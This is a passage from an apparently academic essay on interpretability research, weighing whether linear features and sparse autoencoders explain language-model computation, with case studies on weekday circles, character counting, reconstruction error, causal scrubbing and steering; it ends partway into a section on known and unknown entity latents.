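With linear features, the doubt is about whether the network can be decomposed, whereas in the scientific examples it is mostly about the model. The reconstruction Σ fᵢdᵢ + b can be decomposed by design, since we can delete any term and leave the others unchanged. But the network's later layers may not treat the terms separately, and then target decomposition fails.

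Suppose a network's score is L = f × r₁, the product of a feature and part of the remainder. If f = 4, L is 2.4 when r₁ = 0.6 and −2.4 when r₁ = −0.6. If r₁ = 0, L is zero whatever f is. No definite share of the 2.4 comes from f, whereas in the earlier toy network, where L was 2f + 0.5r₁r₂, f = 4 contributed exactly 8.

Some interpretability researchers doubt more generally that features are the units of computation. They accept that networks represent many things as directions, but they think even a very long list of features would leave out a lot of what a network does. People who accept the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, on which every feature is a direction, often also assume that each direction stands for one thing a person can understand. Together, these claims imply that a long enough list of features would describe everything the network does, so someone could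 check a model for danger by reading the list.

A variable can have a role in a computation without having a meaning in terms of the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which corresponds to nothing the user typed. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it, and they would probably not recognize a counter that way. A system can also do something without representing it internally. A chess program may prefer a move because its search through thousands of continuations went better, and no part of the program need represent that reason. Even when a feature exists, finding it may not complete the explanation. If a model has a direction for Arabic text, we still have to explain how the model recognizes Arabic.

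A longer list of features can also be a worse description. A network might identify playing cards by combining four directions for suits with thirteen for ranks, while a large autoencoder might learn 52 latents, one for each card. If the network's answer depends only on rank, "the card was a queen" is a better explanation than "the card was the queen of hearts" by both Strevens's and Woodward's standards. The 52 latents distinguish suits, which make no difference to the answer, and they hide the fact that the network represents suit and rank separately.

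The 52 latents are still useful because they divide the inputs into cases. If the network behaves uniformly within each case, a researcher can predict its behaviour by checking each case. Finding the true variables may be much harder. Even for a small network trained only on modular addition, researchers gave three successive accounts of its nonlinear layer. They first said that the layer multiplies two numbers, and later that it approximates the product using squares, since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. They finally found that it approximates an integral whose value is the right answer. All three accounts fit the layer's output, but they describe different mechanisms.

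### Days of the week

Engels and colleagues asked two open language models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 of 144 right and Llama got 143. In both models, the activations for the starting day or month lay roughly on a circle in calendar order.

To test whether the models use the circle, the team replaced the point for one day with the point for another. They also set the rest of the activation to its average so that it couldn't supply the original day. In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The team then tried points throughout the circle's plane, and the results suggested that Mistral reads the day from the angle.

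No single direction would be enough for this. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each day is 51.4 degrees after the one before, Tuesday and Sunday have the same strength, 0.62, along the direction that points to Monday, so changing that strength cannot turn one into the other. Two directions are enough, and so is a group of latents. Engels and colleagues also found the weekday plane by grouping similar latents of an autoencoder trained on layer 8 of Mistral. After an edit in that plane, the new answer led the old one by an average of 2.0 on the model's scoring scale, compared with 2.6 for the circle they fitted directly. When they applied both to layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.3, but the fitted circle gave none.

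A set of linear features can therefore explain why the model answers from Monday rather than Tuesday, as long as the explanation treats the latents as a group. Leaving out the order of the days would be a serious flaw if the model calculated by moving around the circle, for example by rotating Monday's point 103 degrees to reach Wednesday.

At least one model does not calculate this way. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. Its representations of the months form a circle, but the model first adds six and eight to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. For the addition it uses features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, as suits decimal arithmetic, rather than every 12. The edits by Engels and colleagues would succeed on either account, because the later layers could read the starting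 month from the circle and then add by any method. In this case, inferring the calculation from the curve would give the wrong mechanism, while listing the months as separate features would miss only their arrangement.

### Between the days

The curve could still matter for the activations between one day and the next. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B from one day to another, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

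The jumps occur because the straight line leaves the circle. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. The team also measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without edits. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. For people's ages, it was 5.2 for the curve and 13.5 for the straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for steering a model's predictions towards a chosen distribution of numbers.

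These experiments are good evidence against steering along one straight line but weaker evidence against linear features, because a researcher could also steer from Monday to Thursday in three short straight steps, each lowering one day's latent while raising the next day's. The midpoint of each step would be 0.90 from the centre, quite close to the circle.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the stretches of the curve between the days represent anything in the model. Wurgaft and colleagues had edited layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered the same model around the same kind of curve at layer 2, its behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states.

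Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that the stretches between weekdays could represent. The obvious candidate was time of day, since Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts too, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours.

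Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre along the line for one of the two days. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the surrounding text shifted the activations for all seven days together and left the gaps between them largely empty.

For weekdays, then, the smooth curve is the idealization, and seven linear features describe the model better. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for continuous quantities such as colour. They also say that nobody fully understands why models respond less to small edits in some regions, which limits what we can conclude from the step-like behaviour. But the time-of-day experiments do not depend on that.

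### Counting characters

A count is a harder test for a list of features because it has many ordered values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues 2026, first released in October 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the line, compare this with the usual width, and estimate whether the next word will fit. In one example, the line has 42 characters, the limit is 50, and the next word is "aluminum", so the model has to start a new line.

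A linear probe on an early layer accounts for 98.5 percent of the variance in the character count, but the count is not represented along a single direction. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace. Ten features together cover the curve, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters.

When the team zeroed the six-dimensional subspace at one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next and hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the part of the activation that corresponds to 42 characters with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they edited only the six dimensions.

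The model would need a curve because attention compares two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If the count c and the width w each lay on a straight line, the result would be proportional to c × w. At 42 characters this is 2,100 for a width of 50 and 4,200 for a width of 100, so it would be higher for the line of text with more room. On a circle, the result is the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is highest when they line up. Suppose that 200 characters make a full turn, so that each adds 1.8 degrees, and that an attention head (one of the parallel units that carry out attention) rotates one circle by 8 characters. The result is then 1 when 8 characters remain and 0 when 58 remain. Claude's curves are more complicated, but each head similarly rotates one curve to line up with the other at some offset, and several heads with different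 offsets together estimate the remaining space.

Linear features can also describe this mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues began that way, with a graph of features for the position in the line, its width and the characters remaining. An activation rebuilt from the ten count features alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks. But the description becomes long. With ten more features for the width, a reader would have up to 100 pairs to consider, and would have to notice that their effects depend mainly on the difference between the count and the width. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length and work a "complexity tax". For line-breaking, a group of features can give the right mechanism without the curve, but a single direction for the count gives the wrong one, despite the nearly perfect probe.

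The curve may not be the whole mechanism in every setting. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that zeroing a helix of character counts at layer 5 had little effect on line-breaking within the normal range of counts, though errors grew as lines became wider. Perhaps another part of the network could count well enough at ordinary widths, like the backup neuron in Hall's example. In the same paper, fine-tuning that pulled the activations towards an ideal helix gave an average error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for fine-tuning on the task itself, so making activations follow a neat curve more closely need not make a model better at the task.

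### Symbols stored by size

All the curves so far lie in flat slices of activation space. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found the exception mentioned earlier, where a vector's length gives a symbol's place in a list. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single activation vector after each one.

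They first expected each position in the sequence to have its own directions. To test this, they swapped the supposed directions for some positions between two sequences and checked whether the network produced the sequence that should result. The swap always worked in networks with activations of 1,024 numbers but never in those with 48 or 64, although the smaller networks repeated ordinary sequences correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

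The small networks instead use a symbol's size to mark its position. Let symbol a be (1, 0) and symbol b be (0, 1), and suppose the network stores the first symbol at full strength, the second at a tenth and the third at a hundredth. The sequence a, b, a becomes (1.01, 0.1). To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the strongest symbol, subtracts it, and goes on to the next strongest. The number 1.01 combines the first a and the last, so finding the third symbol is like reading the last digit of a decimal. No direction's strength indicates the third symbol. The team calls this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

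They then designed a matching edit, which changes a symbol by subtracting its vector and adding the new symbol's vector, both scaled for the position. Changing the third symbol of the toy sequence from a to b gives (1, 0.11). With learned vectors and scales, these edits worked 83 percent of the time in networks of size 48 and 87 percent in networks of size 64.

For these networks, an explanation that assigns each position its own directions is wrong about the mechanism. A successful edit may not show which mechanism a network uses, though, because the onion edit also worked about 95 percent of the time in the largest networks, where separate directions did at least as well. The team tested only tiny networks and no transformers, but suggests that large language models could face similar pressure because they have to fit a great many features into relatively few dimensions.

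Since Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025, work on curves has not produced a clear example of such a code in a pretrained large language model, because a linear map can isolate the subspace that contains each curve. The nearest candidate is refusal, since *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a nonlinear edit controls it much better than a linear one. But a model could store a variable along a direction and still respond best to a nonlinear edit. Finding a successful nonlinear map would not be enough either, because Sutter's team proved that such maps can match a network to almost any algorithm.

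### When an omission becomes a mistake

Even if large models store every variable linearly, they may combine the variables in ways that a list of features misrepresents. The interaction between harm and refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was one example. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for such combinations more generally by training an autoencoder together with a component that captures interactions between features. Claflin then varied two properties of the text independently and edited the interaction features. The effect of one property on the model's output sometimes depended on the other, so their effects did not always add up.

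A researcher can include an interaction like this in an explanation and still use linear features. For example, "The model refuses when harm and refusal features are both strong" describes two directions and the product of their activations. The common practice of listing features with a separate contribution for each is misleading, because the reader will add the contributions up.

The same distinction applies to curvature. If the chosen features span the subspace that contains a curve, the explanation leaves out how the features are arranged along it, and this can be added later without withdrawing anything. The seven weekdays and the ten character-count features are examples. An explanation gets the mechanism wrong when it attributes to the network an operation the network does not perform, such as looking up the third symbol in a slot of its own, or comparing a count with a width along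 a single line. Adding detail cannot repair such an explanation, because the detail would contradict it.

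## Does the part left out change what the model does?

Strevens, Woodward, and Batterman and Rice would all let a researcher leave out a remainder that makes no difference to the behaviour in question. Defenders and critics of linear features disagree about whether real remainders meet this condition. A defender expects the remainder to be noise, or rare features that a bigger autoencoder would learn, while a critic suspects that the model relies on it. Researchers usually test this by removing the remainder and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become.

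### Running the model on reconstructions

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor has a loss of 0, and one that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. To test an autoencoder, researchers compute the loss again with the reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, gives the usual score:

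loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the loss of the unedited model, H* the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ the loss when the whole activation is zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the same quantity as 1 − (H* − H)/(H₀ − H). An autoencoder that always returns zeros scores 0 percent, and a perfect one scores 100 percent.

High scores are easy to get because zeroing an entire activation nearly destroys the model's ability to predict the next token. Suppose H is 2, H₀ is 12 and H* is 2.5. The autoencoder recovers 95 percent of the loss, but the model now gives the right token only about 61 percent of the probability it gave before (as a geometric mean).

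In *RESAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once with autoencoder reconstructions. Their best autoencoders, with 320 active latents per layer, raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398. If replacing the activations with zeros would have raised it to 10.8, the score would be about 98 percent, even though the right token lost about 13 percent of its probability. These autoencoders learn only what a linear map from the previous chosen layer fails to predict. They left out more of the variance in the activations than ordinary autoencoders did, accounting for 78 to 86 percent compared with 82 to 90 percent, but they preserved the model's predictions better when each reconstruction started from the unedited activation.

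An average over ordinary text also hides changes in individual behaviours. Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens, ten of which are verbs that have to agree with a distant subject, and the reconstruction raises the loss by 3 on those ten and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of each correct verb falls to about a twentieth of what it was, but the average loss rises by only 0.03. With H at 2.3 and H₀ at 10.8, the autoencoder still recovers 99.6 percent. Loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If that token is "is", and the model gave "is" 60 percent and "was" 30 percent before the replacement but gives "is" 60 percent and "banana" 30 percent after it, the loss is the same.

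*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at one place in Gemma 3 1B on three behaviours: copying, subject–verb agreement, and naming the recipient in a sentence about a gift. Reconstruction error hardly correlated with two measures of how badly the latents' separate effects predict their joint effect, with all six correlations between −0.11 and 0.03. SAEBench calls the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder.

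The remainder clearly mattered for one behaviour, subject–verb agreement. *RelP* (2025), which presents a method for finding the parts of a model that produce a behaviour, reports that deleting the remainders of the activations passed from layer to layer severely disrupted agreement. Deleting the remainders of what the attention and neuron layers each add had a smaller effect, probably because each adds only a little to the running activation, which carries everything that earlier layers have computed.

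Deleting the remainder can also improve the predictions. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a model running on reconstructions had a lower loss than the original. The researchers split the remainder into a part along the direction in which the model's prediction changes fastest and a part at right angles to it. For tiny changes, the part at right angles should have no effect, but adding it back to the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.33. The autoencoder would score above 100 percent, but the remainder still makes a difference to what the original model does, because deleting it changes the predictions.

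### Two parts of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, taken from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They divided the error into the part that a linear map of the activation predicts (linear error) and the rest (nonlinear error). The activations came from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily.

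The linear map predicted about half of the error overall, but the share fell as autoencoders gained latents or used more of them at once. The size of the error was much easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe on the activation alone explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger autoencoders mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

At the middle layers of the two Gemma models, adding latents to the autoencoder shrank the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same size, as long as the number of latents active at once did not change. At other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly as the autoencoder grew. It also fell when the autoencoder could use more latents per token, though this made the description less sparse. If the trend at the middle layers continues, researchers cannot remove the nonlinear error just by training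 bigger autoencoders.

The team then tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the model's performance. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one part of the error and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have restored slightly more. A defender of linear features therefore cannot dismiss the nonlinear error as having no effect on the model.

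However, the result does not show that the nonlinear error carries information relevant to any particular behaviour. Restoring either part moves the activation closer to the original, and we would expect that to help regardless of what the part contains.

Engels and colleagues suggest that some nonlinear error may be what they call introduced error, the mistakes an autoencoder makes about features it has learned. Suppose an autoencoder keeps a latent when its strength is above 0.5 and drops it otherwise. If the strength is 0.3, the error is 0.3 times the latent's direction, and if the strength is 0.8, the error is zero. No linear map can reproduce that jump, so some of the error counts as nonlinear even though the only thing missing is a linear feature.

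To test whether their split could identify such mistakes, the team built data in which they knew the source of the error. They treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as activations, passed them through the autoencoder again, and added random noise either to the data or to the output. Their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the output but only 0.14 with the noise added to the data. If real activations resemble reconstructions, this suggests that nonlinear error consists largely of the autoencoder's own mistakes.

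In a second experiment, the team kept the learned directions but chose the strengths afresh for each input with a slower, more accurate procedure. The unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, and the nonlinear error hardly changed. If the autoencoder is making mistakes, they may be in the directions, since better strengths did not correct them. The activations may also contain something dense that no short list of directions can describe.

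Training autoencoders on narrower data shrinks their error without removing its nonlinear part. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained only on clinical text left a smaller error in Gemma 2 9B than the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders did, but a larger fraction of that error was nonlinear. Researchers can therefore leave out less when they explain how a model reads medical notes, though the part they leave out is harder to describe.

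### Are these errors worse than random ones?

An error might also change the model's predictions more than its size would suggest. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 by replacing activations in GPT-2 Small with either the reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. He compared the predictions using KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. At each layer, the reconstruction changed the predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random point did. He called the errors pathological. If they are, a researcher could make the remainder smaller without making the reconstruction more faithful to the model.

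Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that the comparison was unfair. A model's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, but Gurnee's random steps were equally likely to go in any direction. Such a step is mostly in directions where activations hardly vary, and the model may respond to it less for that reason. An earlier study had tried to fix this by moving the activation x towards another activation y. But the step y − x includes −x, so it partly erases x, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this erasure caused much of the step's effect.

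They proposed using the difference y − z between two other activations, which follows the natural directions of variation without erasing anything. In one version, y and z were real activations. In another, they were random points with the same pattern of variation as real ones. The two versions gave almost the same results on about 2 million tokens of web text.

With this baseline, the reconstructions no longer looked pathological. At layer 6, autoencoders of every sparsity changed the predictions about as much as the new random steps did. The agreement varied considerably from layer to layer, which Lee and Heimersheim do not explain, so Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the effect disappears. The correction also gives linear features only limited support, because an autoencoder's error still changes the predictions about as much as a realistic disturbance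 of the same length does.

End-to-end autoencoders learn to preserve the model's output instead of its activations, and their errors are long but have little effect on its predictions. Lee and Heimersheim stretched these errors beyond their natural length and found that the effect stayed low up to a distance of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at the layer they tested are on average about 82 apart. The length of such an autoencoder's error is therefore a poor guide to whether one may omit it.

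### A few enormous numbers

The length of a remainder can mislead for another reason. In many language models, a few of the numbers in an activation become very large on certain tokens, often the first in a text. These massive activations help the model direct its attention. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these few numbers can account for most of the variance in the activations. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance lay along a single direction.

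An autoencoder can then score very well by reconstructing that one direction. Suppose the total variance is 1,000, of which 990 lies along the dominant direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs that part perfectly and captures 7 of the other 10 units explains 99.7 percent of the variance but misses 30 percent of what lies outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan found a more extreme case in Qwen 2.5 7B, where their autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. That 33 percent could easily contain the information that determines which of two verbs the model predicts.

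Massive activations probably inflate loss recovered too. Zeroing an activation vector removes these very large values along with everything else, so an autoencoder that restored only them might already recover much of the loss.

They also distort judgements about which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero, then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents did not reappear. This happens because several latents can together reconstruct the dominant direction. For example, an autoencoder could build the activation (80, 0) from 50 times (0.8, 0.6) plus 50 times (0.8, −0.6), so that the second coordinates, 30 and −30, cancel. Zeroing the first latent leaves (40, −30), and the −30 corresponds to nothing in the original activation. In four of the models, removing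 only this sideways part of a latent caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage from removing the whole latent.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 percent of the 50 most important latents then reappeared in other runs, and the reconstructions damaged the model up to 44 percent less. The error outside the dominant direction fell by a third in Qwen 2.5 7B but by less than 5 percent in the other models, so even the improved autoencoders leave out a substantial part of the activations.

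The problem does not undermine every published result. For the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders that Engels and colleagues used, the true error outside the dominant direction was only 2 to 5 percent larger than the reported error. For Qwen Scope, a newer collection, it was typically about 99 times larger, until Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8 percent of activations that were extremely long.

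### Exchanging the remainder instead of deleting it

Deleting the remainder gives the later layers an activation that no input would have produced, so loss may rise because the activation is unfamiliar rather than because the remainder contained information. Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, meaning the model's later activations hardly change when someone moves the activation a short distance. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from latents have no such plateaus. Deleting the remainder also tests only one value for it, zero.

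It is better to exchange the remainder. The researcher keeps the features at the strengths they have on input A and inserts the remainder from another natural input B, so that the activation becomes

x′ = (x_A − r_A) + r_B

and then checks whether the behaviour changes. If many remainders from many inputs all leave it unchanged, the remainder is conditionally irrelevant to the behaviour in Woodward's sense.

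In the toy network, L = 2f + 0.5r₁r₂, and the network chooses "is" when L is above zero. Input A has the remainder (0.6, −0.8), and we exchange it for (0.8, 0.6) from another input:

| Strength of the feature | L with its own remainder | L with the remainder deleted | L with the other remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 4 | 7.76 ("is") | 8.00 ("is") | 8.24 ("is") |
| f = 0.1 | −0.04 ("are") | 0.20 ("is") | 0.44 ("is") |

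The exchange flips the verb only when the feature is weak.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, gives a general argument for exchanging a part's value rather than deleting it. When people say that part of a network doesn't matter to a behaviour, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the behaviour, and seldom that the later layers ignore it entirely. If the later layers did ignore it, replacing its values with huge numbers would change nothing. Inserting the part's value from a randomly chosen input tests exactly the usual claim, because the value remains typical and loses only its connection with the present input. Setting the part to zero or to its average tests a different claim, about a slightly different model.

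Causal scrubbing applies this idea to a whole explanation at once. The researcher states which parts of the network correspond to which steps of a simple algorithm. The procedure then makes every swap the explanation permits. A part that supposedly does not matter gets its value from a random input, and a part that supposedly represents some variable gets its value from an input on which that variable is the same. If the explanation is right, the scrubbed network should perform about as well as the original. The score is 100 percent if the loss does not change and 0 percent if it rises to the level produced by shuffling the correct answers.

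Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, like "(())" but not "())(". One claim in their explanation was that an attention head writes the proportion of opening parentheses along a single direction. They treated the rest of the head's output as irrelevant and exchanged it, so the experiment tested a linear feature and its remainder. With this claim and another about which heads pass information to the output, the explanation scored 88 percent. Adding a third claim, about how another head checks the nesting of the parentheses, lowered the score to 72 percent. The explanation was roughly right but incomplete. Because a single score covers so many exchanges, we can't tell how much of the loss came from the remainder.

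Their other test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A comes up again. In a two-layer network, the textbook account of induction scored 35 percent. When the team expanded the account to let information flow along more paths, the score rose to 86 percent. Deleting the heads involved would have confirmed that they matter to induction, but it would not have shown how much the textbook account left out.

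The method has several limits:

- It cannot separate two properties that always occur together in the data.
- It permits an exchange only when two inputs agree exactly on a variable. Linear features have continuous strengths, so two inputs almost never agree exactly.
- A wrong explanation can score too well. Suppose the network makes two errors that are always equal, both +1 or both −1, so that their sum is 2 or −2. If the explanation treats them as unrelated, the procedure draws them from different inputs, and half the time they cancel. The scrubbed network then performs better than it should.

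Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later said the method's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up interpretability work a few months later. He thinks few people adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, which he thinks they deserve. Another researcher replied that explanations of very small networks had done well, including an explanation of a network that does modular arithmetic.

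When researchers exchange a remainder by the formula above, the feature strengths on A and B need not match exactly, because the features are set to their strengths on input A. However, x′ may combine natural parts in a way that does not occur naturally. If the remainder from B overlaps with the features' directions, inserting it also changes the strengths that the later layers read. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a B on which the features have similar strengths, and they can run the autoencoder on x′ to check that the strengths are still as intended.

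The choice of natural values also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced each latent's strength in GPT-2 with its strength on tokens of any kind, only 4 percent of the 50 most important latents reappeared in another run, about as few as when they used zeros. When they changed a latent's strength only where it was active, and drew the new strength only from tokens on which it was active, 83 percent reappeared. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5 percent reappeared with the second method.

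*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) comes close to the exchange test on real activations. The task is subject–verb agreement, and the measure is the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, like L in the toy network. The researchers edited a feature and recorded how much this difference changed. They then rebuilt the later activation from its exact latent strengths after the edit and its remainder from before the edit. Over 9,600 edits, this reconstruction missed the true change by 0.17 on average, with a median of 0.06. Because the latent strengths were exact, the misses came from the change in the remainder.

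When an edit pushes a latent just below the autoencoder's cut-off, the reconstruction loses it abruptly, and its contribution moves into the remainder. The features change a lot, but the remainder changes by a similar amount in the opposite direction, so the activation itself hardly changes. On about half of the edits, combining the old remainder with exact feature strengths gave an average error of 0.27, while combining it with strengths predicted by the researchers' simplified graph gave 0.15. More accurate feature strengths therefore made the prediction worse, because the features and the remainder change together. The experiment covers a single pair of autoencoders and a single task, and the old remainder comes from the same input rather than a different one, so it doesn't show how much the verb depends on the remainder in general.

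### How small is small enough?

An effect of 0.17 changes the odds of "is" over "are" by a factof about 1.2. That is enough to reverse the model's choice if the odds were nearly even, but it would make little difference if they were a thousand to one. A researcher therefore has to decide how large an effect would matter to the explanandum before calling the remainder irrelevant. The range of effects too small to matter is called the equivalence margin.

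Finding no effect does not remove the need for the margin. If a researcher exchanges the remainder on 20 inputs and the verb never flips, the true rate of flipping could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. It takes about 300 exchanges without a flip to bring that upper limit below 1 percent. Small experiments seldom detect an effect, so anyone who accepts a null result as evidence of irrelevance can reach that conclusion by collecting too little data.

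The remainder can be called irrelevant only if the whole interval of plausible effects lies inside the margin. Suppose the margin for changes in L is 0.25 in either direction. An experiment that puts the average change between −0.9 and 1.1 has found no significant effect, but it doesn't show that the remainder is irrelevant. If the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is significant but small enough to support the claim that the remainder does not matter. Regulators use the same logic for generic drugs. They usually require the 90 percent confidence interval for a generic's absorption, relative to the original drug, to fall between 80 and 125 percent.

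Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, or they will be tempted to choose one that the results satisfy. They also need to apply it to the right quantity. If r₁r₂ in the toy network is 0.48 on half of the inputs and −0.48 on the other half, random exchanges change L by zero on average, but at f = 0.1 half of the exchanges flip the verb. So if the explanation is about which verb the network chooses, the margin should apply to the share of exchanges that flip it.

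*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides formal tests of this general kind for circuits, the small parts of a network that supposedly carry out a task. The tests check, among other things, how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour and whether it contains anything unnecessary. The researchers applied them to six circuits from earlier papers. A corresponding test for linear features would require that swapping the remainder flips the output on less than a stated share of inputs.

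The right share depends on what the explanation is for. A margin of 1 percent may be fine for explaining how a model usually chooses its verbs, but it would be useless for explaining a failure that occurs once in ten thousand conversations. Strevens's entailment test requires more than a margin on a sample can show, because exchanges provide evidence only about inputs like those the researcher tried.

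It helps to test separately at different strengths of the feature. Suppose f is close to zero on one input in 200, and exchanges flip the verb half the time on those inputs and never on the others. The flip rate over all inputs is 0.25 percent, within a margin of 1 percent. But it is 50 percent on the inputs where f is near zero, so the feature does not explain the choice of verb there.

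## Does the model use the features at the values they naturally take?

An explanation in linear features implies that the features it keeps bring about the behaviour. Defenders and critics disagree about this claim, as well as the one about the remainder the explanation leaves out. Defenders often point to steering. When researchers steer a feature and the output changes as its label predicts, they conclude that the model uses the feature. Critics reply that steering shows only what a feature can do when researchers push it far enough.

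Researchers normally steer at high strengths. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for features that separate Gemma 3's default assistant from the characters it plays. They labelled each feature by adding or subtracting its direction at every token and judging the resulting text. To make the effects easy to read, they steered at twice the highest strength they had observed. They argue that steering shows causal relationships, whereas activation statistics identify only correlates.

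A feature's natural range is the set of values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs. Suppose a feature's strength f lies between 0 and 30 on all ordinary text, and later layers compute a score 0.05f + max(0, f − 40). At f = 15, the feature contributes 0.75 to the score. If someone steers it to 118, it contributes 83.9, and 78 of that comes from the second term, which is zero on all ordinary text. The steering experiment would show that the feature can control the score, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how the model normally computes the score.

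### Four claims and three tests

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, distinguish four claims about a feature:

- Association: the feature's strength differs between inputs that have some property and inputs that lack it.
- Control: setting the feature to a stated value changes the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: a value that the feature takes naturally on inputs that show the behaviour is enough to produce the behaviour on other inputs.
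- Use: the model's own computation of the behaviour depends on the feature.

They test sufficiency and use on pairs of inputs. The target input, c₁, shows more of the behaviour than the comparison input, c₀. The feature's natural values on them are Z₁ and Z₀, and Y(c, Z) is the average behaviour on inputs c with the feature set to Z. The natural contrast is Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀). Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal does the reverse:

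installation = (Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)) / natural contrast

removal = (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)) / natural contrast

Both are interchange interventions, but they measure how much of the difference in behaviour an edit transfers, whereas interchange accuracy measures how often the edit succeeds.

Another test, downstream rescue, begins with an edit to an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researcher then restores the feature to its natural value and leaves the earlier edit in place. If Y_U is the behaviour under the earlier edit alone and Y_R is the behaviour after the restoration, then

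rescue = (Y_R − Y_U) / (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U)

Installation measures sufficiency. To measure whether the model uses a feature, Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue results, because either test alone can miss one that it does use.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

In 2025, Ferrando and colleagues reported that Gemma 2 2B has latents that track whether the model can recall facts about an entity, such as a film or a basketball player. Steering the latent that marks entities as unknown made the model decline to answer questions about an entity, a behavior Che and Li call abstention.

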